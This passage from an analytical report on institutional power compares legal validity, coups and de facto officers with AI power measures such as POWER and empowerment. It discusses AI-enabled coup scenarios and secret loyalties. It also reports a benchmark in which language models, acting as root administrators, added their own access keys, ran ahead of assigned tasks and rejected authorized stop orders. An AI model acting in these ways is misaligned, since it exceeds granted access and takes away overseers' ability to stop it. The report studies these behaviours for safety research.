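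*Norton* quotes a definition from an earlier Connecticut case, under which the acts of a de facto officer bind the public in four situations:

1. No one knows of any appointment, but the person's reputation, or general acquiescence, leads people to accept them as the officer.
2. The appointment is valid, but the officer has failed to meet some requirement, such as taking an oath.
3. The appointment is void because the officer was ineligible or the appointing body lacked the power, and the public does not know this.
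4. The appointment was made under an unconstitutional law that no court has yet struck down.

Tennessee's constitution required judges to be at least thirty. When a younger man became a judge, the state's courts held that he could be removed, but that any decisions he made before then were binding. In *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"*, F. M. Auburn describes a New Zealand prisoner whose judge turned out to have been invalidly appointed. The court held that the conviction was lawful.

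A modeller can represent the doctrine by adding a second source of power in the style of the Event Calculus rules:

```
(1) holdsAt( pow(X, convict) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( judge(X) = true, T )

(2) holdsAt( pow(X, convict) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( office(judge) = true, T ),
        holdsAt( apparent_judge(X) = true, T ),
        not holdsAt( title_rejected(X) = true, T )
```

Under rule 1 alone, the New Zealand conviction is void. Rule 2 makes it valid as long as the office exists, the person appears to hold it and no court has rejected the person's title. An official's power therefore depends partly on what people believe about the official. The investor lost because the Shelby County commissioners fail the first condition of rule 2. The U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody can be an officer, even de facto, without an office to fill.

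Rule 2 would protect a skilled impostor as well as an honest judge with a defective appointment. The New Zealand judges tried to prevent this by excluding "mere usurpers". One of them defined these as people without a colourable title, meaning a claim to the office that looks valid on its face. But a good forgery also looks valid, so a modeller who wants to exclude forgers must add a condition about how the person obtained the title.

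American courts are still working out where the limits lie. In November 2025, a federal judge dismissed the indictments of James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, because the prosecutor who obtained them held her post unlawfully. Government lawyers had argued that she was at least a de facto officer and that the US attorney general had since approved her work. According to the ABA Journal, the judge objected that accepting such later approval would let the government send any private citizen into the grand jury room. Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reported that two of the three judges hearing the government's appeal seemed to agree that the appointment doomed the cases.

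### When a change of rules is legal

Someone who already has the power to change rules may not need force or forgery. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) extends InstAL, an institutional language based on answer set programming, with rules of the form "A counts as changing a rule in context C". A change is legal if such a rule is active and its conditions still hold once the effects of the change are taken into account. Only legal changes take effect.

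Each legal change produces a new version of the institution with its own past, present and future, so a retroactive change alters what was officially the case last year. The old version stays available for comparison. In one of the paper's examples, Ada and Bertrand can change the law if both vote for the change and neither is a criminal. They pass a law that anyone found guilty of a crime becomes a criminal. A court then finds Bertrand guilty. When the two try to repeal the law, their votes have no effect because Bertrand is now a criminal under it.

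Some retroactive changes would remove the power needed to make them. Suppose a parliament votes today to abolish, as of yesterday, the rule that lets it abolish rules. If the change took effect, the parliament would have had no power to vote for it, so in the model the change does not occur. Abolishing the rule from tomorrow creates no such contradiction.

The most elaborate example has a monarch and a parliament, each with the power to change any rule retroactively:

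| Time | Event | Does the fence have to be white? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parliament votes that people who build a fence must paint it white | There is no fence yet |
| 2 | Somebody builds a fence | Yes |
| 3 | The monarch repeals the rule with effect from time 1 | No, and officially it never did |
| 4 | Parliament abolishes the monarch's power to repeal rules, with effect from time 0 | Yes, because the monarch's repeal is now void |

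The monarch's decree was valid at time 3 and void from time 4 onwards, although the decree itself had not changed. Whether an act is valid therefore depends on both the version of the rules being applied and when the act took place.

Parliament wins here only because the monarch used a turn on fences. The monarch's power covers every rule, including the ones that give effect to parliament's votes. If the monarch had abolished those rules at time 3, parliament's vote at time 4 would have had no effect. That single legal step would have made the monarch the only lawmaker, and a program checking it would have detected no violation.

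A designer can guard against this by adding conditions on what a change may do. King and colleagues give an example based on British tax law and the European Convention on Human Rights. In their model, the government can change the tax rules only if the change does not impose a tax obligation on people for a time when they had none. The government then tries to replace the current tax rule with an older, stricter one, backdated to the start. The repeal of the current rule takes effect because it imposes no such obligation, but the older rule is not reinstated because it would impose one. The country therefore has no tax rule.

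A similar condition could void any change that strips another body of its power to make rules. It would also have to void any attempt to repeal it, or the monarch could repeal the condition first and then abolish parliament's powers.

In the tax example, the modeller also has to decide what kind of limit the Convention imposes. Parliament passed a backdated tax on partnerships abroad in 2008, though the model treats such a tax as impossible. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, distinguishes limits on which rules a lawmaker should make from limits on which changes a lawmaker can enact. If the Convention only limits what Parliament should do, the 2008 tax is valid and Britain is in breach of the Convention, much as the priest's wedding is valid and he is answerable to his bishop.

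### A coup that succeeds

In King and colleagues' model, an institution keeps operating as before after an illegal change to its rules. After a successful coup, however, officials enforce the new rules, and a court eventually has to decide which rules it is applying.

Pakistan's president, Iskander Mirza, annulled the country's constitution in October 1958, although it gave him no power to do so. The supreme court took up the resulting case, *State v. Dosso*, six days after the coup, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir drew on the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen and held that a successful revolution destroys the old legal order. He concluded that Mirza's order was the law because his revolution had succeeded. The day after the judgment, General Ayub Khan removed Mirza and sent him into exile. In 1972, the Supreme Court of Pakistan overruled *Dosso* in the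 Asma Jilani case and called Munir's principle "wholly unsustainable".

Southern Rhodesia was a harder case because the old government had not given up. Ian Smith, the British colony's prime minister, declared independence in November 1965. The governor dismissed him and Britain suspended the colony's legislature, but Smith and the legislature carried on. Five days before the declaration, the colony's government had lawfully detained Daniel Madzimbamuto under emergency powers. When those powers lapsed the following February, Smith's government kept him in prison under new regulations, and his wife challenged his detention in court.

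Most of the Rhodesian appeal judges held that Smith's government was in effective control and could do whatever its lawful predecessor could have done. But they found the regulation used to detain Madzimbamuto invalid, so he won his appeal. The government immediately issued another detention order under a different regulation, and he remained in custody.

The Privy Council, the court in London that heard appeals from the colonies, ruled in 1968 that the new regulations were void. It did not dispute that a coup can eventually create a lawful government, and it saw no reason to disagree with the result in *Dosso*, where the new rulers had no rival. But Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia. The judges thought it would be absurd if Smith's government had become lawful, because Britain would then have been opposing the lawful ruler by asserting its own lawful right.

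Lord Pearce dissented. He agreed that the government was unlawful but would have upheld its acts as far as they were reasonably needed for the orderly running of the country, did not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and did not directly help the usurpers or go against the lawful sovereign's policy. He thought the detention met these conditions.

The logic of Jones and Sergot can represent both sides without contradiction, with s for the old constitution and s′ for the new one. Smith's regulation is void in s and valid in s′, just as a nod can be a "yes" in France and a "no" in Bulgaria. But Madzimbamuto's jailer has only one door, and either he opens it or he doesn't. At each stage of a coup, a modeller can derive some conclusions from the rules and has to supply others:

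| Stage | What follows from the rules | What the modeller has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders proclaim a new constitution | The proclamation is void under the old constitution and valid under the new one | Which constitution is in force |
| Two governments compete | Each government's orders are valid under its own constitution and void under the other | Which constitution the courts should apply |
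| Officials obey only the new government | Its orders are still void under the old constitution | Whether success creates validity, and what counts as success |
| The new government falls | All its laws were void under the restored constitution | Which of its acts to keep anyway |

Munir's principle fills the gap at the third stage. A modeller could write it as a rule that a constitution is in force if officials follow it and no rival government is fighting for control. The rule is hard to place, because the old constitution did not contain it and a new constitution cannot establish its own authority by containing it, since any gang could write the same rule into its own code.

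In *Texas v. White*, decided after the American Civil War, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld acts of the defeated Confederate states that were necessary for peace and good order, such as those governing marriages and land sales, and rejected acts that supported the rebellion. This distinction is easy to write as a counts-as rule, but someone still has to sort the acts, and some may fit both categories, such as a tax law that may pay for both schools and soldiers.

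During the rebellion, courts outside Rhodesia disagreed about whether to recognize the acts of its officials. An English court refused to recognize a divorce granted by a judge who took office after the declaration of independence. A New Zealand court gave effect to a Rhodesian court official's authorization to administer a dead person's estate, although one of Smith's ministers had appointed the official. Auburn points out that the two acts were similar for this purpose, since both concerned ordinary private life. A couple could be divorced in Rhodesia and still married in England. The logic can easily represent this result, but that does not solve the practical problem for someone who wants to remarry.

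In the alignment framework, Smith's government had illegitimate abilities. *Dosso*'s principle would repair them by granting a matching power, a repair that Marino and his coauthors reject unless it has an independent justification. The Privy Council refused to grant the power, but no ruling could take away the abilities, and Britain never sent anyone to take over the prisons. Rhodesian judges later decided that they could remain in office only if they treated Smith's government as lawful.

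### AI-enabled coups

Those judges could have resigned, and some of the jailers could have refused to come to work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could make such refusals irrelevant. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and that established democracies are not immune.

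They identify three risk factors:

- The leaders of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that would be hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the AI capabilities that a coup requires.

Their longer summary, also called *AI-enabled coups*, explains why the first matters. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and either group can refuse. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Wiblin (2025) outlines three ways such a coup might happen: somebody subverts the existing armed forces, a private group builds its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances.

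These differ in how much an institutional model could detect. A private army's orders would be void under the constitution, and the model would classify them correctly, but that would not stop the army. An elected leader might proceed by valid steps, as the monarch could have done at time 3. Secret loyalties are the hardest to detect. If an AI system validly holds a post in the defence ministry, its orders are valid whether it issues them for the minister or for the engineer who trained it. The record of powers and acts would be the same in both cases, because the operator E does not represent motives.

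Designers could require AI soldiers and clerks to check the chain of authority before obeying an order. This would tie abilities more closely to institutional powers, as the warehouse keeper does when he reads the bankruptcy order, and a dismissed general could not move an army of such machines. The check would not stop a leader who had changed the rules legally, or someone who controlled the root authority, whereas human soldiers sometimes refuse even validly authorized orders.

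AI would also weaken the case for treating success as a source of validity. When Munir asked whether a revolution had succeeded, the answer depended on whether thousands of judges, police officers and tax collectors had accepted the new order, even if only by continuing to work. If AI systems loyal to one person did all those jobs, they would follow the new constitution immediately, and the coup would pass Munir's test even if no human except its leader had accepted it.

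## What measures of reachable outcomes miss, and what an institutional layer adds

AI safety researchers measure an agent's power by what it could bring about, whatever office, if any, it holds. Their measures can therefore account for the tanks a coup leader controls, which a program that marks his decrees as void does not show.

### POWER and empowerment

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, in which the world is a set of states and what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number, and a range of goals is a probability distribution D over reward functions. V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the most reward that an agent starting in state s can expect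 to collect if it acts perfectly. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Then:

POWER<sub>D</sub>(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × 𝔼<sub>R∼D</sub>[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula measures how well the agent could do from s at a goal drawn at random, averaged over all the draws (𝔼 stands for the average). It subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over already being in s. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

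Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, and a choice of three states raises this to 3/4. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The proof covers optimal agents in finite environments.

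Empowerment is an older measure and does without goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an agent's actions as signals that travel through the environment to the agent's own sensor, and measure how much information can get through:

Emp = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the sensor reading that follows, and I(A; S′) is the number of bits the reading carries about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions of A. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that the agent need not follow the maximizing distribution, since empowerment measures only its potential influence.

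In a deterministic world, empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. Actions with the same effect on the sensor count once. For example, turning a page with the left hand or the right is one action if the sensor registers only which page is open, and two if it also registers which hand turned it.

### Newer measures of human power

Empowerment can be high even if none of the reachable outcomes matter to anyone. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with an example in which a robot can give a human one of two interfaces. The first has seven switches that are irrelevant to all four of the human's possible goals, and the second lets the human attain any of the four. Over three steps, the switches give the human 9 bits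 of empowerment and the useful interface gives about 3.7, so a robot that maximized the human's empowerment would choose the switches.

The same paper considers "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about the human's goal from the course of events. If somebody rewires the interface so that pursuing each goal produces the outcome of a different one, goal revelation stays the same, even though the human never gets what he wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of goals attained can guarantee anything about the power people retain.

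*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed such a measure as an objective for AI systems, which would then try to increase people's power. In all five training runs in a small simulated world, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way so that a human could pass, although it did not know where the human wanted to go.

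Let C<sub>h</sub>(s, g) be the probability that person h would attain goal g from state s, discounted for delay. The person's power is then:

W<sub>h</sub>(s) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> C<sub>h</sub>(s, g)<sup>ζ</sup>

Someone who can choose among k goals and be certain of attaining any of them has log<sub>2</sub> k bits. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses that have four possible results between them is worth log<sub>2</sub>(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

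*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of this formula from axioms, three of which leave no place for how a person acquired an ability. A person's capability may depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. All goals count alike. The total for a population may depend only on how much power people have, not on who has it. If a thief locks an owner out of his house and the two swap scores, the total stays the same. If the theft moves a little power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, the total rises, because another axiom favours equality.

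Their robot would still have some reason not to help the thief, because social norms enter the measure through the robot's model of human behaviour. If people attain more of their goals when everyone expects others to respect property, then a robot that breaks the norm reduces their power. The measure therefore protects useful norms, whether or not anybody enacted them, but does not protect a validly enacted rule that helps nobody attain their goals.

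### One account and two ways in

Suppose a club keeps its money in an account, and an agent that controls the account can pay a supplier, pay itself or do nothing. Each choice leads with certainty to a different final state. In the first version, the club has appointed the agent treasurer, with the power to make any payment. In the second, the agent holds no office and logs in with a stolen password.

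In both versions, the agent can reach three distinguishable states, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. With independent random rewards, its POWER is 3/4 in both. Heitzig and Potham's formula also gives 1.58 bits for both if the three final states are the possible goals and discounting is negligible.

Recording authority in the states, by marking the treasurer's payments "authorized" and the thief's "unauthorized", doesn't change their empowerment, since each can still reach three states. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), which extends empowerment to groups, uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the state count. Choosing what the sensor reads doesn't help either, because how the agent gained access has already fixed the label, so the label adds no new outcomes to select.

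The labels can also make the problem worse. Suppose the treasurer has also stolen the password, and the account's log records which route the treasurer used for a payment. The treasurer can now reach five states: either of two payments by either route, or no payment. Its empowerment rises to log<sub>2</sub> 5, about 2.32 bits, so a treasurer that wanted to maximize its empowerment would have a reason to keep the stolen password.

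POWER can reflect the labels, because rewards attach to states. Suppose the distribution D always gives unauthorized payments a reward of 0 and draws the other rewards as before. The thief's best choice is then to do nothing, so its POWER falls to 1/2, while the treasurer's stays at 3/4. But the modeller has written the distinction into D by hand. A distribution that gave 0 to authorized payments instead would reverse the result, and one that rewarded only the account's balance would make the labels irrelevant.

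Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the choice of distribution, so they compare two situations under every way of reassigning a distribution's rewards to states and see which has more POWER in most of them. The treasurer and the thief tie in this comparison, because for each assignment that favours the treasurer, swapping the rewards of corresponding authorized and unauthorized states gives one that favours the thief by the same amount.

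POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally. Since some sequence of keystrokes is the correct password, an agent that has only found the login page has almost as much POWER as one that knows the password, provided γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues point out the same problem with lottery tickets, since there is always a policy of buying the winning one. They offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows.

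These measures can give sensible results where institutions work, because enforcement changes what happens later. Banks reverse fraudulent payments and the police arrest thieves. If the bank reverses everything the thief does, the balance a month later is the same whatever the thief chose, and its empowerment over that balance is 0. But the difference between the thief and an honest treasurer then comes entirely from enforcement. If the thief had also taken over the bank, its empowerment would again be 1.58 bits, the same as the treasurer's.

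### Counting only the acts that a power covers

The formalisms in the earlier sections can supply what is missing. An Event Calculus program, for example, can list the institutional powers an agent holds at any moment. Let Cov(s) be the set of actions that are open to the agent in state s and that either fall under one of its powers or need no power. A covered version of empowerment takes the maximum over those actions only:

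Emp<sub>cov</sub> = max<sub>p(a), a ∈ Cov(s)</sub> I(A; S′)

The treasurer has the power to make both payments, and doing nothing needs no power, so the treasurer still has three options, or log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The thief lacks the power to make either payment, so only doing nothing is counted, which gives log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits.

Now suppose the agent gets the appointment in a third way, by lying to the members about the other candidate and winning the vote. The club's rules require only a majority at a properly called meeting, and the agent has one. The appointment is valid, so the covered count is 1.58 bits again.

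| How the agent controls the account | Empowerment | Covered empowerment | POWER | Covered POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest appointment | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Stolen password | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Appointment by a manipulated but valid vote | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The POWER columns assume independent random rewards. The thief's covered POWER stays above 0 because even an agent that can only do nothing gets an average reward of 1/2.

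The club could add a rule that lies about a candidate make an appointment void, much as a death threat to the officer made a marriage void. The covered count in the third row would then fall to 0, but only because somebody had thought of the rule. The count doesn't show whether an appointment won by lying is rightful under the club's existing rules.

An agent can also have the power to do something without having permission to do it. If the club forbids its treasurer to pay itself but leaves the treasurer's power to do so in place, such a payment is valid but forbidden. If we count only permitted acts, the treasurer has two options, or 1 bit.

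The covered count would be a poor safety measure on its own, because an agent that had stolen the passwords to every bank account in the country would score 0 bits. Subtracting the covered count from the ordinary one is more useful, and gives 0 for the honest treasurer and 1.58 for the thief. The difference measures the thief's "illegitimate ability", in the sense of the alignment framework that Marino, Sileno and their coauthors built for the bankrupt broker. It is also 0 for the treasurer who lied, so it doesn't distinguish that treasurer from the honest one.

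To measure power over several steps, a modeller has to recompute Cov(s) after each action, because an action can create or remove powers. An agent that holds no office but can win tomorrow's vote has 0 covered bits over one step and at least 1.58 over two. The measure can therefore detect an agent accumulating power by valid means, but it doesn't distinguish a campaign for office from the start of a takeover.

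### Who can finish a workflow

The measures so far apply to one agent at a time, apart from Heitzig and Potham's totals. Marino and colleagues, in their workshop paper on organizational workflows, compare the agents in an organization with each other. They model the workflow as a Petri net, list which agents can perform each step, and calculate four indices:

- **Usability** is an agent's average share of the steps in a run. Agents who can all perform the same step split the credit for it.
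- **Gatekeeper** gives credit for steps that later steps depend on, again split among the agents who can perform them.
- **Shapley–Shubik**, an index from the study of voting, is the probability that an agent is the one who makes a group able to finish the workflow, if agents join the group in random order.
- **Banzhaf**, also from voting, counts the groups that can finish the workflow with the agent but not without it.

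In one of their test cases, three agents carry out three steps in a row. All three can perform the first two steps, but only agent 1 can perform the last.

| Index | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Gatekeeper | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Usability figures are averages over runs that stop after one, two or three steps. Agent 1's share of those runs is 1/3, 1/3 and 5/9, which averages 0.407. The Gatekeeper index misses the bottleneck because no step depends on the last one. Both voting indices assign all the power to agent 1, since it can finish the workflow alone and the others cannot finish it without agent 1. These indices take a lot of computation because the number of possible groups doubles with each additional agent.

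Marino and colleagues set aside institutional power "for simplicity" and measure only what agents can do in practice. They suggest that later work could treat institutional power as a kind of causation between symbols, which a Petri net could also represent.

The omission matters if, say, the last step is releasing a payment and agent 1 can do it only because it has stolen a key. All twelve figures stay the same. A modeller could instead list who has the institutional power to perform each step. The list for the last step would be empty, so no group could validly finish the workflow and the voting indices would have no credit to distribute. This would show the organization that it needs to appoint somebody to perform that step.

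### SysAdmin: authority as a judge understands it

All these measures concern what an agent could do. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) describes a July 2026 benchmark that tests what language models actually do as administrators of a Linux machine. The models have root permissions, which let a user change almost anything on the system, so a count of reachable outcomes would be much the same for a careful administrator and a rogue one.

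The researchers define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For example, a model that has to set up secure remote logins might add its own key to the root account so it can always get back in. The benchmark treats "legitimate privilege escalation" as safe if the task requires it.

Seven models, since superseded, each worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The conditions differed in whether the instructions threatened termination for a low pass rate and whether they mentioned that somebody would review the model's approach for shortcuts. One of the seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged all the records, including its own, and flagged 51 cases of power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged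 from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models below 2%. Power-seeking was more common on tasks where the models struggled, with a rate of 8.7% when they took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% when they took five or fewer.

The reviewers checked only a sample of the unflagged cases. They found nothing and assumed the rest were harmless too, so the true rates could be higher.

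The benchmark depends on the distinction that POWER and empowerment lack, but it has no formal list of powers. The judge uses the model's original instructions, commands and stated reasoning to decide whether an action was sanctioned. Installing monitoring tools, for example, is suspicious unless the instructions included this. Azarm and colleagues concede that what a task requires is as ambiguous for the judge as for the model. The judge flagged too much at first, so they revised its prompts. They also tuned it not to flag unneeded use of *sudo*, the command for acting as root, where that was standard practice, and so made standard practice a source of authority by their own decision.

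Many of the benchmark's examples are also cases of misuse rather than usurpation. A model with root permissions that adds its own key is using its granted access for a purpose nobody approved. The covered count would not detect this if the model's role included the power to add keys. To detect it, the designer would have to write a narrower power or a separate prohibition.

Some of the flagged behaviour came from a mistake about authority. The models could see the names of all their upcoming tasks but were supposed to wait for each one to be assigned. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the list as permission to continue, guessed what the next task involved and started work. The researchers think much of this was hallucination rather than strategy, and that it inflated the model's score. In counts-as terms, the model treated a task's appearance on the list as counting as an assignment.

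A similar dispute arose over orders to stop. During some tasks, the researchers sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its work. The alert included a code, ALPHA-7, that the original instructions had mentioned, and the researchers intended a message with this code to count as a valid order. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts on the grounds that they came from the user rather than the system and that an attacker could have copied the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and in one case demanded a signed message, although no procedure for signing existed. Azarm and colleagues record these refusals as resistance to legitimate oversight, separately from the power-seeking scores.

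Opus had a point about the code, because anyone who had read the instructions could repeat it, just as anyone with the club's password could log in. But the researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation, so under the rule Opus applied, nobody had the power to stop it.

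## Why validity presupposes legitimacy

The dispute over the ALPHA-7 alerts turned on whose messages count as orders. A formal list of powers would not have settled it, because the researchers' rule and the rule Claude Opus applied produce different lists. Every formalism that works out validity from rules has this limit:

1. An act is valid if its agent holds a power that covers it.
2. The agent holds that power either because somebody used another power to confer it or because the modeller's rules and starting facts supply it directly.
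3. Tracing the powers back therefore leads to a root authority, which rests on rules and facts that the modeller entered as given.
4. The formalism does not test whether those rules and facts ought to bind anyone.
5. A finding of validity therefore certifies only that the act conforms to them. To conclude that the act was a rightful use of power, one has to add that the institution was entitled to rule.

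In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino and his coauthors hold that conferring a power requires a power. But the starting powers in their Lego example come from rules with no trigger, which fix the initial state.

On this argument, a tyrant's decrees may be valid, but anyone who treats a decree as rightful because it is valid has already assumed that the root authority is rightful.

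### Two valleys with the same charter

Suppose two valleys, Eastdale and Westdale, each have a river, a council of five and a charter. The charters are identical except for the names. Each council has the power to set a water levy, and residents who don't pay lose the power to draw water. In Eastdale, the residents wrote the charter together and all agreed to it. In Westdale, soldiers seized the valley, copied Eastdale's charter and made five of their officers the council.

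A modeller who formalises both charters gets two sets of rules and starting facts that differ only in names. The axioms of the counts-as logics hold for every institution and every agent, so replacing the names turns any derivation about Eastdale into one about Westdale. If Eastdale's levy is valid, so is Westdale's. Likewise, any definition of "legitimate" that uses only the formalism's vocabulary applies to both Eastdale and Westdale or to neither.

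The "formal institutional legitimacy" of Marino and his coauthors is a definition of this kind. It only compares abilities with powers, so if the two valleys also work in the same way physically, Westdale passes whenever Eastdale does. In this report's terms, it is a test of validity. The word "formal" indicates this limit, and the question of what would justify granting an agent more authority is outside the paper's scope.

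From Westdale's charter one can derive D<sub>w</sub>OE<sub>r</sub>paid, "it is official in Westdale that resident r ought to pay the levy". To conclude that she ought to pay, one needs the extra premise D<sub>w</sub>OE<sub>r</sub>paid → OE<sub>r</sub>paid. Somebody who accepts such a premise for Eastdale but not for Westdale has taken a position on which council has the right to rule. Adam and colleagues never use O outside D<sub>s</sub>, because they hold that what is ideal is always relative to an institution, so their framework does not allow the premise.

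A modeller could record how each council came to power and add a rule that a council installed by force has no powers. Westdale's levy would then be void, but the two institutions would no longer share every axiom, and neither charter contains the new rule. Westdale's officers would leave the rule out of their own model, and the logic provides no grounds for choosing between the two models. King notes that institutions can arise through legislation, contract or social acceptance, but he defines an institution as a set of related counts-as rules however it arose.

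Philosophers who judge institutions by their results may think the example proves little, since Westdale's officers might manage the river just as well as Eastdale's council. A better example for them would be two councils with the same charter, whose levies would both be valid even if one council managed the river well and the other ruined it.

### Where Kelsen and Hart end the chain

In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen asks why a hanging is an execution and not a murder. It is an execution because a court ordered it under a criminal law, which the legislature enacted using powers granted by the constitution. An older constitution may have authorized the present one, but eventually there is a first constitution that no earlier law authorized. Kelsen denies that the fact of its creation can make it binding, because facts alone don't imply that anyone ought to do anything. Anyone who treats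 the laws as binding must therefore presuppose a "basic norm", roughly, that one ought to behave as the constitution prescribes.

Kelsen did not mean this as a justification. He thought it irrelevant to legal science whether a new constitution came from a mass movement or a small group, and whether its makers used force. He would have treated Eastdale and Westdale alike, as long as people in both valleys by and large followed the rules. He even calls a government "legitimate" if it makes effective laws under an effective constitution, as Westdale's officers do.

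Presupposing the basic norm is also optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* cites Kelsen's remark that an anarchist who taught law could describe it as a system of valid norms without approving of it. Similarly, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a Catholic priest who is an expert in Jewish law and can work out what it requires without accepting it. The output of an Event Calculus program is best read the same way, as a statement of what follows for anyone who accepts the rules. When Chief Justice Munir relied on Kelsen to uphold Pakistan's coup, he treated a description of what lawyers presuppose as a reason to presuppose it.

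Hart instead ends the chain with a social fact. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he traces a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council to an order by the Minister of Health, the order to a statute, and the statute to the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Hart calls this rule a "rule of recognition". It exists because judges and other officials use it to identify the law. In his view it is neither valid nor invalid, much as nobody can check whether the standard metre bar in Paris is a metre long. People can still ask whether the rule does more good than evil, or whether they have a moral obligation to support it, but these are not questions about legal validity.

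The two accounts can disagree about where one legal system ends and another begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives the example of Canada's 1982 constitution, which an Act of the UK Parliament created. Tracing the chain of authorizations puts Canadian and English law under a single basic norm. Yet a UK repeal of the Act would have no legal effect in Canada. A certificate checker with cascading revocation would wrongly treat the repeal as cancelling everything further down the chain. Hart's account avoids this error because it depends on the rule that Canadian officials actually use.

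Hart's account doesn't favour Eastdale over Westdale either. It requires only that people generally obey the valid rules and that officials accept the rule of recognition as a common standard. Westdale meets both conditions, since its residents pay the levy and its officers accept their rule of recognition. Suber, in *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, points out that such obedience is far from consent, since citizens may be passive and may not even know what the law is. On his reading, Hart meant to explain legality, not legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no legal positivist argues that people should obey a law just because it is valid.

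Suber also considers how an ultimate rule could be justified. It could justify itself, but anyone can use such a rule, and tyrants could "give themselves the power to give themselves power". He concludes that the final source of authority must lie outside the legal system. Researchers have tried to formalize three such sources: what members accept, how well the rules serve chosen values, and whether the procedure for making them is democratic.

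### What the members accept

In *The logic of acceptance* (Lorini, Longin and colleagues, 2009), an institution's rules and facts depend on what its members accept rather than on an external designer. The rules and facts change when those acceptances change.

In *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) write A<sub>I:x</sub>φ for "if the agents in I function together as members of x, they accept φ". As Adam and colleagues explain, φ is an institutional fact of x if every group accepts it while functioning as members of x. "φ counts as ψ in x" means that the implication φ → ψ is an institutional fact of x but does not hold in every institution.

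This logic lets Eastdale and Westdale differ, since Westdale's residents might not accept the council. But only the acceptances of people who function as members of the institution make a difference. If a group does not function as members of x, the "if" part of the definition is false, so A<sub>I:x</sub>φ is true whatever φ is. A Westdale resident who rejects the charter outright therefore cannot prevent anything from being an institutional fact there.

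Herzig and Lorini also describe a rule for groups with leaders:

A<sub>I:x</sub>((⋀<sub>i∈Leader(x)</sub> A<sub>i:x</sub>φ) → φ)

Under this rule, the members accept that whatever all the leaders accept is so. If Westdale's residents accept this rule, the five officers can decide everything else among themselves.

People can also accept things they don't believe. Herzig and Lorini borrow an example from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, in which the Communist Party of Ruritania accepted in the late 1980s that capitalist countries would soon perish, although none of its members really believed it. Westdale's residents could likewise accept that the council has a right to rule, perhaps because they are afraid to object. Descriptive legitimacy depends on what people believe, so the logic captures at most this kind of legitimacy, and only where members believe what they accept.

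Adam and colleagues object that the logic suits only informal institutions, because it implies that all members are always aware of every institutional fact. That may be true of two children playing a game, but no citizen knows every provision of a tax code.

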